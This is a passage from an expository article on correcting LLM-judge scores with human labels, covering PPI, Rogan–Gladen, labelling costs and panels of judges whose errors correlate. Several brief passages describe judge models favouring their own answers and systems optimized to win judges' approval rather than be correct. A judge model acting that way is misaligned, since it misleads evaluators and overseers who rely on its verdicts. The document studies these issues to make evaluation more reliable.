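| Better chatbot, same judge errors | 80% | 78% | 80% | 72% | 67.6% |
| Same quality, collapsed judge | 60% | 90% | 100% | 84% | 75.1% |

The first row illustrates Lee and colleagues' argument for Rogan–Gladen. The judge's average error changes with the mix of good and bad answers. It overstated the old chatbot's score by six points but understates the new one's by two. PPI still subtracts the six points, which makes the corrected score worse than the raw one. PPI++ is even less accurate because it gives more weight to the old human labels. Rogan–Gladen corrects the score using only the judge's error rates, which haven't changed, so it gives the right answer. Lee and colleagues simulated this by holding true accuracy at 50% while varying the labelled set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. With the judge in this example,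 PPI is wrong by four tenths of the gap between the two accuracies, or up to 10 points.

Their argument assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they acknowledge that a change in the length or style of answers could alter both. The second row shows what happens when they change. Rogan–Gladen treats a pass rate of 90% as the top of the judge's range, so it estimates that every answer is good. This is the worst of the four estimates, in the situation that an evaluator most needs to detect. If the officials labelled 200 new answers instead, they would find that the judge passes 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones. Rogan–Gladen would then be undefined, while PPI++ would give the judge's scores a weight close to zero and rely almost entirely on the labels.

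Chen and colleagues favour PPI++ for its efficiency. They prove that with a random sample, PPI's standard error in large samples is never larger than Rogan–Gladen's, and equals it only when the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, treating about 10% of the votes as labelled and repeating the split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful. The judges in that test were poor, with Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46. On older Arena votes, Lee and colleagues obtained 95% Rogan–Gladen intervals 18 to 27 points wide.

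The disagreement is mostly about which situation evaluators are in. Chen and colleagues assume a fresh random sample and leave changed data to future work, while Lee and colleagues accept a larger standard error to protect against one kind of change. An agency that can label a new random sample for each version of the chatbot should use PPI++. An agency that can't should use Rogan–Gladen only if it has evidence that the judge's error rates are stable.

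Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that stability on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, the better judge had a J of 0.64 on Gemma's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's, close enough for one set of labels to serve both. In biology, its J was 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's, and reusing one set of labels for both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies such a mismatch.

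Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between models before anyone relies on shared labels. He adds that a difference near zero is necessary for sharing labels but not sufficient. For example, suppose the agency's judge becomes more lenient towards everything, so that its sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 1.00 and the share of bad answers it passes rises from 0.30 to 0.40. J is still 0.60, but the pass rate rises to 76%, and Rogan–Gladen with the old rates gives 77% for a chatbot that is right 60% of the time. The agency should therefore check sensitivity and specificity separately. Either check requires labels for each model, so reusing labels saves much less work. Comparing two versions also takes many labels. With 200 fresh labels for each and a standard error of about 2.7 points on each score, their scores have to differ by nearly 8 points before the 95% interval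 for the difference excludes zero.

A third method limits the error rates that the judge is assumed to have. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) choose the combination of true score, sensitivity and specificity that makes all the observed data most likely. Without limits on the error rates, this is equivalent to PPI++ when labels are pass-or-fail and samples are large. With few labels, the best fit can involve implausible error rates, so they restrict each rate to a range, normally the central 75% of the values that the labelled sample supports. In the agency's example, sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.86 and 0.92, and the share of bad answers passed between 0.25 and 0.36.

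A 75% range will often exclude the true rate, so the method accepts some bias to get a smaller standard error. In the paper's experiments, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that use a single set of error rates, which makes the typical error about 5% smaller. A version that estimates separate rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest. The method doesn't settle the dispute over changed data, because it too assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same system. If the ranges were estimated from an old chatbot's answers, they could confine the estimate to the wrong values.

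### A false finding in 860 essays

In September 2026, Arawjo used real essays to show how an uncorrected judge can produce a false research result. He took 860 essays on four topics from ELLIPSE, a collection of writing by American students learning English that trained human raters had already scored. The average human scores for the four topics were between 3.06 and 3.15 on a five-point scale. A statistical test gave a *p-value* of 0.47, which is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the topics were equal, so the human scores contain no evidence of a difference.

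Arawjo then imagined a careful researcher who doesn't have those scores. Six models from six providers grade every essay, and the researcher averages their scores. Two people grade a random 30 essays from each topic without knowing which topic each essay belongs to. The people and the models agree with a weighted kappa of 0.66, which counts as "substantial" on the usual scale. The researcher therefore tests the models' scores directly and finds that essays on distance learning score 0.17 points below essays on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003).

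The difference came from the models, which scored essays on being busy 0.15 points higher than the human raters did and essays on distance learning 0.06 points lower. Errors of that size barely affect kappa because they are small compared with the differences between individual essays. But if scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of 200 essays has a standard error of only 0.04, so a bias of 0.15 looks like a strong effect. Averaging the six models' scores didn't remove the bias because the models shared it.

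When Arawjo applied a PPI correction, the p-value for differences between the topics rose to 0.31, and no pair of topics differed significantly. He then repeated the labelling with 300 random draws of 30 essays per topic. The corrected analysis would have led to a false finding in 3.7% of the draws, while the uncorrected one would have done so in all of them, because relabelling doesn't change the models' scores.

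The 120 human labels on their own would also have led to a false finding in only 3.7% of the draws, so the researcher could have avoided the mistake by ignoring the models. The correction adds precision. Arawjo also chose the four topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example can't show whether the correction preserves real differences. A second demonstration tests this with invented data. A new instruction shortens an AI coach's feedback and improves it by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge scores longer text higher, which almost exactly cancels the gain. The difference in raw scores is −0.08 points. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected difference is +1.43, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction revealed the improvement in about 63% of 60 repetitions, so it would often miss an improvement of this size with so few labels.

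A higher kappa would not have protected the researcher. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, tests on raw judge scores produced the most false findings when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because systematic error is easier to detect, and to mistake for a real effect, when a judge makes little random error. Arawjo concludes that researchers should correct the scores even when agreement is high.

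### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies have begun to ask evaluators to report uncertainty, but they do not prescribe a correction for a judge's errors. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices. According to Arawjo, the draft recommends confidence intervals but makes no recommendations for judge scores or small samples. A related NIST publication, AI 800-3, proposes statistical models that often measure uncertainty more precisely. It illustrates them with 22 language models on three benchmarks that have fixed answers, so the example doesn't deal with a judge's errors.

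In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to disclose the judge's version and prompt, report confidence intervals, and explain how and to what extent people audited the automated grades. It warns that a judge used to count a model's refusals may systematically misclassify them, and it recommends human spot checks to catch and correct these errors.

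An evaluator could follow most of this advice and still report the wrong score. The guidance illustrates confidence intervals with a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right and has an interval from 74% to 89%. That interval accounts for chance in which questions were included in the test, but not for errors by a judge that marked the answers. Correcting only the answers that people check barely changes the score. If officials checked 200 of the agency's 10,000 graded answers and corrected the 36 mistakes they found, there would be 12 fewer passes, and the pass rate would fall from 66% to 65.9%. To reach 60%, the agency also has to subtract the six-point error measured in the random sample from the pass rate of the 9,800 answers that nobody checked.

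## How much human labelling a judge can replace

The agency's best estimate combined 200 human labels with the judge's verdicts on 10,000 more answers. Its standard error was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the labels alone. Officials would have had to label about 321 answers to get the same precision without the judge. This is the estimate's *effective sample size*. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore replaced only about 121 human labels.

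### Why more verdicts stop helping

For *n* human labels, *N* further answers that only the judge has graded, and a correlation of ρ between judge and human scores, PPI++ with the best weight gives

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

The squared correlation in the agency's example is about 0.385.

| Answers graded only by the judge | Effective sample size of 200 labels |
|---|---|
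| 0 | 200 |
| 200 | 248 |
| 1,000 | 294 |
| 10,000 | 321 |
| Unlimited | 325 |

The squared correlation, ρ², is the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's scores predict, here 38.5%. Extra verdicts from the judge average out that share, but only more human labels can average out the other 61.5%. The judge can therefore multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), or 1.63 for the agency, however many items it grades. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method that uses only the scores can beat this limit.

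Simulations match the formula. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a study using only human labels needed 197 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Adding 5,000 judged items, with a correlation of 0.7 between judge and human labels, reduced this to 123 with plain PPI and 102 with PPI++.

A judge's agreement rate doesn't determine how many labels it can replace. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a program passes 90% of its answers at random without reading them. The program agrees with the truth on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers, the same rate as the agency's judge, and its average score is correct. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, so it can't replace any labels.

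### The factor-two limit

Evaluators most need help with the newest systems, which may be better at the task than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels if it agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds. The limit holds because the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is then at most one half.

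If a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 90 of those answers correctly, the judge makes as many errors as the chatbot. At best, the judge catches all 10 bad answers, and its 10 errors are good answers that it fails. Every answer it passes is then good, but so are half of the 20 it fails. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give at most the precision of 360 human labels alone.

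The general proof replaces each verdict with the probability *c* that an answer with that verdict is good, which is 1 for a pass and 0.5 for a fail in this example. It then has three steps:

1. Among answers with the same *c*, the human labels have a variance of c(1 − c), which the judge can't explain. Someone who guessed "good" with probability *c* would be wrong 2c(1 − c) of the time. The unexplained variance is therefore half the error rate of such guesses.
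2. If the judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the system fails, so are these guesses. With *a* for the system's success rate, the unexplained variance is at least (1 − a)/2.
3. The total variance of the labels is a(1 − a), so the unexplained share is at least 1/(2a). Since *a* can't exceed 1, that share is at least one half.

The same argument applies to judges that return probabilities, at least when the evaluator uses PPI. It also implies that the limit is generally 2 divided by the ratio of the judge's errors to the system's, so a judge that makes half as many errors as the system has a limit of 4 instead of 2.

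The agency's judge is wrong on 18% of answers while the chatbot fails on 40%, so the factor-two limit doesn't apply, although the judge still doesn't double the effective number of labels. An unchanged judge replaces fewer labels as the chatbot improves. If developers raised the chatbot's success rate to 90% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the judge would be wrong on 12% of answers while the chatbot failed on 10%, and the limit would apply. The squared correlation would fall to 0.24, and 200 labels combined with the judge would be as informative as at most 264 labels alone.

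The gain is small when the system correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong. For yes-or-no questions, Dorner and colleagues show that the judge then increases the effective sample size by at most 12.5%. In the earlier example, where the judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and model A answers 90, the increase is about 1%.

On MMLU, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 70B judged each answer by comparing it with their own, as in the ranking tests. The gain exceeded a factor of two only when these judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, and was often far below two. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's verdicts were used in place of expert votes on six models, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it.

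Using the judge's probabilities in place of its single answers helped, but not enough to exceed the limit. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain was still below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and slightly above two for Llama-3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the judge. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects didn't change the result much. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the gain stayed below two in every subject.

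All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges are far more capable, but so are the systems they grade, and the limit depends only on how capable the judge is relative to the system it grades.

### When checking is easier than doing

On MMLU, the judge had to answer each question itself, so judging was exactly as hard as the task. Many other evaluations don't require the judge to solve the task. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that in medicine the judge usually gets a reference answer or a rubric. A model that couldn't have made the diagnosis may still detect that an answer names a different disease from the reference.

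Han and colleagues gave their judges reference answers, and most of the judges correlated with the experts at 0.80 or higher. With such a judge, each human label can be as informative as 2.8 or more labels without one. Judges can also agree closely with experts when the task is narrow. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted AI responses to surgical patients' questions into four categories, using the same explicit framework as the physicians. It agreed with them on 93.1% of responses, with a kappa of 0.852. For pass-or-fail labels with balanced errors, kappa equals the correlation, and a correlation of 0.852 would make each human label as informative as about 3.6.

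Writing reference answers also takes human work, which a count of labels leaves out. Reference answers save effort when many systems answer the same questions, as on a benchmark. But citizens keep asking the agency's chatbot new questions, and writing a reference answer to each one takes an official more work than labelling the chatbot's answer.

Without a reference or rubric, even strong recent judges can be poor substitutes for human labellers. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had frontier models judge the same blinded comparisons as medical specialists. The models mostly agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so much that its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the specialists' (Kendall's tau of −0.20).

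Part of the gap between model judges and human experts is noise in the experts' own scores, which no judge could predict. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared a panel of model judges with expert panels on hospital cases and found rank correlations of 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.52 for safety. If ordinary correlations were similar, adding the models' scores would make each expert score as informative as about 1.9 expert scores for diagnosis and 1.4 for safety. When a second expert panel rescored 30 cases, its correlations with the first were only 0.40 and 0.29. By this measure, the second panel would replace fewer of the first panel's scores than the models would.

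### The cheapest mix of people and judge

Since a judge's verdicts cost money too, the cheapest plan depends on prices as well as on the correlation. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best share of items for people to label. Let the judge grade *T* items, let people label a random share *h* of them, and let *r* be the price of a verdict divided by the price of a human label. Measured in human labels, the plan costs T(h + r). With PPI++, its variance is the variance of a single human label multiplied by

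[ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/h] / T

Multiplying cost by variance cancels *T* and leaves two terms that depend on *h*:

hρ² + r(1 − ρ²)/h

The first term rises with *h* and the second falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

h = √( r × (1 − ρ²) / ρ² )

Suppose a clinician's label costs 75 times as much as a judge's verdict, a little more than the minimum ratio of 64 that Yang and colleagues estimated for human annotation, and assume the agency's squared correlation of 0.385. The best share of items for clinicians to label is then √(0.615 / (75 × 0.385)) ≈ 0.146, or about 15%. To match the precision of 325 human labels, the evaluator buys 218 human labels and about 1,495 verdicts. The verdicts cost as much as 20 labels, so the total cost is that of 238 labels instead of 325, a saving of about 27%.

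Although a label costs 75 times as much as a verdict from the judge, using the judge saves little because it can't replace most of the labels. Clinicians' work makes up 92% of the bill in the cheapest plan, so cheaper verdicts can only reduce the remaining 8% and allow slightly fewer labels. Even a free judge would save at most ρ², or 38.5%. The table gives the best share of items to label and the resulting saving for this judge and for one with a ρ² of 0.73, about the same as the surgical judge's.

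| Price of a human label | ρ² = 0.385 | ρ² = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 verdicts | Label 40%, save 4% | Label 19%, save 38% |
| 75 verdicts | Label 15%, save 27% | Label 7%, save 62% |
| 1,000 verdicts | Label 4%, save 35% | Label 2%, save 70% |
| Verdicts are free | Save up to 38.5% | Save up to 73% |

The more accurate judge, at a tenth of the price of human labelling, saves almost as much as the less accurate judge does when it is free. When an evaluator has to choose between a cheap judge and a more accurate one, the more accurate one is usually worth paying for.

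The agency can also buy too many verdicts. If a label costs 75 times as much as a verdict, the agency's 10,200 verdicts would cost as much as 136 labels. Together with the 200 actual labels, it would pay the price of 336 labels for the precision of 321. If it wanted only the chatbot's average score, it would do better to have officials label 321 answers and not run the judge. But if it needs the verdicts anyway, for example to hold back bad answers, they add nothing to the cost of the estimate.

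*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a rule for checking a plan afterwards. The share of the budget spent on expensive labels should equal the share of the estimate's variance that comes from having so few of them. In the 15% plan, both are 92%. In the paper's own example, GPT-5 supplied the expensive labels at about 16 times the judge's price. The evaluation had too few of these labels, 50 for 1,000 prompts, because they took about 44% of the budget while their scarcity accounted for about 90% of the variance.

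Measured savings vary widely. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a plan that chose which items to send to an expensive rater, using settings taken from comparisons between other models. It needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena questions with a typical error of five points. The expensive rater in that test was a Gemini model, not a human, and the cheap rater was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. The gains were smaller on a question-answering dataset with human labels, where they used 200 labelled examples to set up the plan.

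A judge can increase the number of human labels needed if the evaluator uses the wrong correction. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested the Rogan–Gladen correction, which inverts the judge's error rates, with eight models that judged one another's multiple-choice answers. Even with free verdicts, the correction required fewer human labels than direct labelling in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but correcting them would take four times as many human labels as labelling GPT-5.5's answers directly.

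At October 2026 prices, the six successful pairings saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pairing. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out that PPI++ avoids the loss of labels in large samples. However, PPI++ can't recover the money spent on useless verdicts.

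### More labels where the judge predicts people poorly

A single correlation can hide large differences between categories. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. Kim proposes a two-stage design in which the judge rates every item and people then rate a random sample, drawn at rates that can differ between categories. Because the researcher sets these rates, the analysis can correct for them, and the estimate stays valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly.

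Kim calculates how many human ratings a study needs to reach a given precision. Suppose the goal is to match the precision of 200 human ratings, and the squared correlation between judge and human ratings is 0.70. If the judge rates 2,000 items, the study needs 65 human ratings. With 100 human ratings, 400 judged items are enough. However many items the judge rates, the study still needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 human ratings.

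Suppose two categories have 500 items each, and the squared correlation between judge and human ratings, ρ², is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. A design can match the precision of 200 human ratings with as few as 94, using 33 in the first category and 61 in the second. The second category gets nearly twice as many because the optimal sampling rates are proportional to √(1 − ρ²). A design with 150 human ratings in the first category and 45 in the second has the same precision but uses more than twice as many in total.

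Sampling both categories at the same rate would take about 101 ratings, so the better allocation saves only seven. Across the cases that Kim examined, the saving reached 12.9% when the squared correlations were 0.8 and 0.1, but was just over 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3. One reason is that the best labelling rate rises with the square root of the variation the judge leaves unexplained, so 3.5 times as much unexplained variation in one category justifies less than twice the labelling rate there. The agency should therefore use separate rates only if its judge is good at one kind of question and nearly useless at another, and it must still weight each category by its share of real traffic.

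The design depends on a squared correlation that the researcher must estimate in a pilot study. If the pilot gives 0.70 but the true value is 0.50, the study with 65 human ratings and 2,000 judged items would have the precision of about 126 human ratings instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value or testing a range of values.

### When a judge is worth using

Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's scores and human labels, based on simulations with his software, evalstats. At 0.4, adding the judge's scores was equivalent to having 1.57 times as many human labels on average, and 1.36 times as many in the least favourable setting. At 0.6, the multiplier was about 2.3. At 0.2, it fell to 1.06 in the worst case, and below a correlation of 0.2 Arawjo advises discarding the judge's scores or improving the judge. For pass-or-fail labels,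 a squared correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and 0.2 to about 0.43. Tests that compare ranks need Spearman's correlation instead, and the judge's scores add less when the true difference between systems is large.

The agency's judge, at 0.385, falls just short, but the rule leaves out prices. Under the cost formula, a judge saves money only if ρ² exceeds 4r/(1 + r)². That threshold is 0.05 when a label costs 75 times as much as a verdict and 0.33 when it costs 10 times as much. The agency's judge is therefore well worth using at the 75-fold gap, provided the agency doesn't buy too many verdicts, but it barely pays for itself at the 10-fold gap.

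A small sample can't reliably show which side of such a threshold a judge is on. If the true squared correlation is 0.385, then 95% of samples of 200 labels would give a value between roughly 0.26 and 0.53. With 30 labels, the minimum that Arawjo recommends for a correction, the range is about 0.1 to 0.8. Thirty labels may therefore be enough to correct a judge's scores, but they give only a very rough estimate of how many labels the judge will save.

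## Panels of model judges and their shared errors

The agency's judge could replace few human labels because its verdicts predicted only 38.5% of the variation in those labels. The agency could run several different model judges on every answer and take the majority verdict, instead of looking for a better judge. A group of judges used this way is called a *panel*.

The argument for panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than a single voter, provided each is right more often than not. If nine judges are each right on 80% of answers and make their errors independently, at least five of them will be right on 98% of answers. With three such judges, the majority is right on 90%. But a majority is less reliable than a single judge when each judge is usually wrong. If nine independent judges are each right only 40% of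 the time on some kind of answer, the majority is right 27% of the time.

### Three small judges in place of a large one

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) brought panels of model judges to wide attention. At the time, evaluators usually relied on GPT-4 alone. The team at Cohere, an AI company, replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions with reference answers, the panel's agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less.

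Part of that lead came from GPT-4's prompt. On the first set of questions, telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73. Haiku alone came within 0.02 of the panel on all three sets and slightly beat it on one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that small models could do this job in 2024 than that combining them helped much. Verga and colleagues did not test mathematics or reasoning.

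### How shared errors shrink a panel

Let *n* be the number of judges and *c* the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of the panel's average error is then [1 + (n − 1)·c]/n times that of one judge. For *m* independent judges it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)·c)

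Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / 4.52 ≈ 2.0 independent votes. The agency can't raise that total above 1/c ≈ 2.3, where c is the correlation, however many judges it adds.

This number describes the precision of the panel's average, not the accuracy of its majority vote. To estimate that accuracy, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a beta-binomial model, in which some answers are easy for all the judges and others are hard for all of them. For nine judges who are each right 80% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.44, the model gives a majority that is right 83% of the time, compared with 98% if their errors were independent. A unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 20 times, instead of once in 262,000.

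For panels made by asking one judge the same question several times, the model predicted accuracy to within two percentage points, while predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by eight or nine. The repeated verdicts had error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97, so asking again improved accuracy little. Five votes from the smallest judge raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

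### A panel from seven model families

Different models might share fewer errors than copies of one model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this in May 2026 on four tasks, with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely of two explanations. Each of these three tasks had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The fourth task, RewardBench, asks which of two chatbot answers is better and has a fixed answer key.

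Kohli marked every verdict right or wrong, calculated the correlation between errors for each of the 36 pairs of judges, and averaged the results. For comparison, Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates but independent errors. On the three language tasks, the simulation used separate error rates for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, so that some of the difficulty common to all judges would not count as dependence.

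| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Whether two judges came from the same model family made little difference to how strongly they were correlated. On MNLI, the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation was between Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

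Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of those fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Comparing the panel with the best judge is also a little unfair, because an evaluator needs human labels to find out which judge is best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of MNLI items, so using the panel instead of picking a judge at random would have gained 4.5 percentage points on average.

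### Stronger judges and larger panels

Newer model judges make fewer errors, but their errors are more correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench comparisons. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had reported that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

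Strong and weak judges shared few errors. A panel of six strong and five weak judges had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority was right on only 91.5% of the same comparisons, less often than the three strong judges alone. On a set of safety comparisons, where the strong judges were less dominant, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The number of effective votes is therefore a poor guide for choosing a panel unless the evaluator also knows how accurate its members are.

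Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the three language tasks with 32 judges and again found about two effective votes. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones whose errors were less similar raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and finding those replacements required human labels.

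Ignoring the correlation between judges can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges compare 100 pairs of answers, an evaluator might count the 1,000 votes as separate observations, although the right unit is the pair. Hossain and colleagues tested both ways of counting on repeated samples of 100 pairs, using ten judges built from five open-weight models. In up to 28% of the samples, the difference was statistically significant when they counted votes but not when they counted pairs.

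### Weighting the judges

A majority vote weights all judges equally, so a better formula might recover some of the lost accuracy. The Dawid–Skene method (1979) estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without needing the correct labels. It assumes that raters err independently for a given true label. If two of three judges both favor long answers, they will often agree, and the method will overestimate their accuracy and underestimate the third judge's. In Kohli's study, Dawid–Skene lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weights based on the judges' known accuracy added at most 0.2 points. Weights that also accounted for error correlations raised accuracy by 1.4 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

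*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for weighting. Its method assumes that the judges' scores depend on several hidden factors, which are the answer's quality and *confounders*, such as length or style, that affect many judges at once. The method estimates these factors from how the scores vary together, then scores each answer on the quality factor alone. With 11 to 20 small judges, the version designed for verdicts and preferences beat majority voting on all six datasets of that kind, by 3 to 21 points. On numerical scores, the largest reduction in error compared with majority voting was 26.8%, on the UltraFeedback dataset. On the same data, the method reduced error by 9% compared with a plain average of the judges' scores.

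The version for numerical scores assumes that quality is the factor behind the strongest shared variation in the judges' scores. This is reasonable for ordinary answers but risky for a system trained on judges' verdicts. When most answers are optimized for the judges' approval, the strongest shared factor may be how convincing an answer looks. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small human-rated set to identify the quality factor when the assumption is in doubt, which makes the method depend on human ratings again.

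Human labels can also show whether a special voting rule is worth using. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose among four rules using 100 labelled examples from each dataset. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, it chose plain majority voting every time.

### Errors that every judge finds plausible

Zhou proves that a large class of voting rules shares one weakness. The proof covers *monotone* rules, under which an extra approval can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Majority voting, unanimity and any other rule that only counts approvals are monotone. It makes three assumptions about wrong answers:

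1. Each wrong answer has a certain plausibility, and all the judges respond to it.
2. The more plausible the answer, the more likely each judge is to accept it.
3. Given that plausibility, the judges decide independently.

Raising the plausibility of a wrong answer then never makes the panel less likely to accept it. The panel's probability of accepting it is at least the product of the individual probabilities, since any sensible rule accepts an answer that every judge has approved. As those probabilities approach 1, so does the panel's. Suppose the chatbot confidently gives last year's deadline, and each of nine judges has a 95% chance of accepting the answer. A majority will accept it almost every time, while a unanimity rule will accept it 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% of the time. The stricter rule helps, but it also rejects more good answers, and its protection disappears as the error becomes more convincing.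 The strict three-family panel in Zhou's self-play experiment still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, much as the proposition predicts.

The proposition's weak point is its assumption that all the judges share a single signal. A panel can avoid this if one judge looks up the deadline, runs the code, or commits to its own answer before reading the candidate's, so that its verdict depends on something other than plausibility. A unanimity rule that includes this judge can reject the error even when the other eight approve. A method such as CARE may also fall outside the proposition, because it can in principle count an approval against an answer when that approval mainly reflects length.

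Judges built on different types of model may still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with typed decision models, which write no text. The two types made correlated errors, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Literal reading of the criteria, shared training and unstated conventions among the human raters could all contribute, but the data could not separate their effects.

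### What panels do well

Panels are good at cancelling biases specific to single models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten current models rate the sentiment and toxicity of short sentences. Averaging three judges that used different models, and whose prompts and scales could also differ, reduced the typical bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. The reduction would be about 42% if the three biases were completely independent, so the models shared little of their general leniency or harshness. Adding more than three judges helped little. The biases were small even before averaging, at 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity on a seven-point scale.

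A panel also dilutes self-preference. If one judge in five favours its own model's answers by one point, the panel's average moves by only 0.2 points. Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had five models rank one another's answers along with their own. If all five favour themselves equally, the effect cancels in the ranking, though a sixth model that was not a judge would be at a disadvantage. Khan used no human labels and presents the result as a measure of the models' preferences, not correctness. A panel does not dilute biases that its judges share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because the judge and the judged model made the same mistakes. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same family, but it also occurred across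 families.

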